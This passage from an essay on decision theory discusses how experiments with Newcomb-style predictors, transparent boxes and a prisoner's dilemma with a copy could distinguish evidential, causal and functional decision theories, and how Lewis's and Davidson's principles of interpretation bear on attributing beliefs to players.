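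Telling players that nobody is simulating them gives them little reason to believe it, since a simulation might be told the same thing. It is better to use a predictor that plainly couldn't run a simulation, even if it is less accurate. Suppose the clerk's table is right 70 per cent of the time for both choices, and the visible sum is 100,000 dollars. An evidential agent expects 700,000 dollars from taking one box and 400,000 from taking two. A causal agent would take one box only if it were more than 25 per cent sure that its choice influences the contents with that reliability, or more than 9 per cent sure that it is a simulation whose choice settles the prediction. Few people would be that sure of either when the predictor is a clerk with a paper form.

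### What the predictor responds to

These tests distinguish EDT from CDT, but an FDT agent can be mistaken for an EDT agent. MacDermott and colleagues compare all three using causal graphs with an extra layer, which gives each ordinary variable a mechanism that determines how it depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for a choice is the agent's policy, or what the agent would do given each thing it might observe. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's mechanism depends on the agent's policy, so the policy affects the payout through both the choice and the prediction.

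The theories differ in which part of this graph they consider changing:

- EDT changes nothing and treats the choice as evidence about the policy, and so about the prediction.
- CDT intervenes on the choice. This cuts the link from the policy to the choice, so the choice no longer indicates the prediction.
- FDT intervenes on the policy, which changes the choice and the prediction together.

MacDermott and colleagues also distinguish "updateful" theories, under which an agent takes account of what it has observed, from "updateless" ones, under which it follows the policy that would have been best before it observed anything. The difference matters in a version of the problem where the agent can see into both boxes, and where the predictor supplies the million only for agents it expects to leave the thousand behind even with the million in view. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents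 that would take both boxes on seeing the million win $11,000 on average, compared with $990,010 for agents that would leave the thousand.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
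| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Five of the six theories recommend taking one box in the standard problem. One of them, updateless CDT, is a causal theory, and its followers need no odd beliefs to take one box. Like an evidential agent, an agent following updateless CDT could report an evidential gap of 0.98, answer that the coin makes no difference, and take one box. The other two problems distinguish updateless CDT from EDT, because an agent following updateless CDT takes only one box when both boxes are transparent, and it defects against its copy.

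The three problems together cannot distinguish EDT from updateful FDT, or updateless EDT from FDT, because the theories in each pair give the same three answers. MacDermott and colleagues expect the first pair to disagree in XOR Blackmail, and the second pair to disagree only in problems such as the smoking gene, whose coherence philosophers question. The answers in the table also depend on assumptions about the agent's beliefs. A causal agent that sees a million dollars may suspect that both it and the money are simulated, in which case it leaves the thousand in the transparent version too.

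The graph also suggests that an experimenter should vary whether the predictor responds to people's policies or tosses a coin. Changing from a responsive predictor to a coin toss makes no difference to a textbook causal agent, but it gives agents of the other five kinds a reason to switch to two boxes.

No test like the coin exists for one of the beliefs relevant to FDT. In the dilemma with a copy, an FDT agent asks what would happen if the program it shares with the copy produced a different output everywhere it ran. An experimenter can alter one computer, but that doesn't change the copy. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say how FDT agents could learn the probabilities of what would happen, even in principle.

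### Odd beliefs and how to interpret them

A sceptic can object that reports and answers about coins are only more behaviour, which beliefs and a rule must also explain. Suppose a one-boxer reports an evidential gap of 0.98 and a causal gap of zero. They might still be a causal agent who believes in influence and fears that the host will empty the box of anyone who admits this belief. If the scoring rule pays at most a dollar, lying costs them less than a dollar. The box may hold a million, so a suspicion of one in a million is enough to make lying worthwhile. With larger payments for accuracy, lying would require a stronger suspicion, but the sceptic can always suppose one.

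Philosophers of mind face the same difficulty with every belief. In 1974 Lewis asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believed, wanted and meant. He proposed several principles. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter must credit Karl with the beliefs that his evidence and upbringing would make reasonable. Under rationalization, Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does. Under a third principle, his beliefs should normally show in what he says. Donald Davidson similarly held that an interpreter has to find people mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, because an interpreter can recognize a mistake only against a background of agreement.

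Charity counts heavily against the sceptic when the sceptic has to attribute a strong belief in influence to the player. A player might watch the clerk at work, say that a coin would make no difference, and leave 100,000 dollars in the transparent box. To explain this choice as a causal agent's, the sceptic has to give the player a credence of more than 25 per cent in an influence that the player denies and has no evidence for. The evidential explanation requires only that the player believe the 70 per cent reliability they were told about. Charity counts much less against the sceptic at the standard payoffs, because a credence of 0.002 in some unknown influence is reasonable.

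Rationalization is a less trustworthy guide here, because people disagree about which rule gives good reasons. Lewis was a two-boxer, and an interpreter who shared his view would tend to look for hidden causal beliefs in every one-boxer, much as Shafir and Tversky did when they wrote of quasi-magical thinking. Davidson later based his own method on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the standard form of EDT. An interpreter who used it on a two-boxer would tend to find doubts about the predictor. To avoid assuming the answer, an interpreter should interpret players' beliefs about boxes, clerks and coins charitably, and leave open how they get from those beliefs to a choice.

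Simplicity narrows the possible explanations further when there are many choices to explain. Suppose someone faces a clerk, a brain scanner and a handwriting expert as predictors, and takes one box whenever the stated reliability is above the evidential threshold. EDT explains these choices with the stated figures. CDT can explain them too, but only by adding a separate belief in influence for each predictor, which happens to rise and fall with that predictor's reliability, and a separate reason why the person denies each belief.

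Measuring both gaps can also identify people who give some weight to each rule. If a player reports gaps of 0.98 and zero, values every extra dollar equally, and switches to taking both boxes at 490,000 dollars, the simplest explanation is that they weight the two rules equally.

Lewis and Davidson disagreed about what it would mean if two interpretations passed every test. Lewis thought it would show that we hadn't yet found all the principles. Davidson thought the two might be different ways of recording the same facts, like temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius. An agent that treats its choice as news and one that treats it as influence differ in more than how they are described, since they answer the question about the coin differently. Davidson's comparison fits better when one observer describes a two-boxer as following CDT and another describes the same person as following the evidential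 formula but counting only interventions as genuine choices. If both descriptions imply the same choices, reports and answers about the coin, the observers may have nothing left to disagree about.
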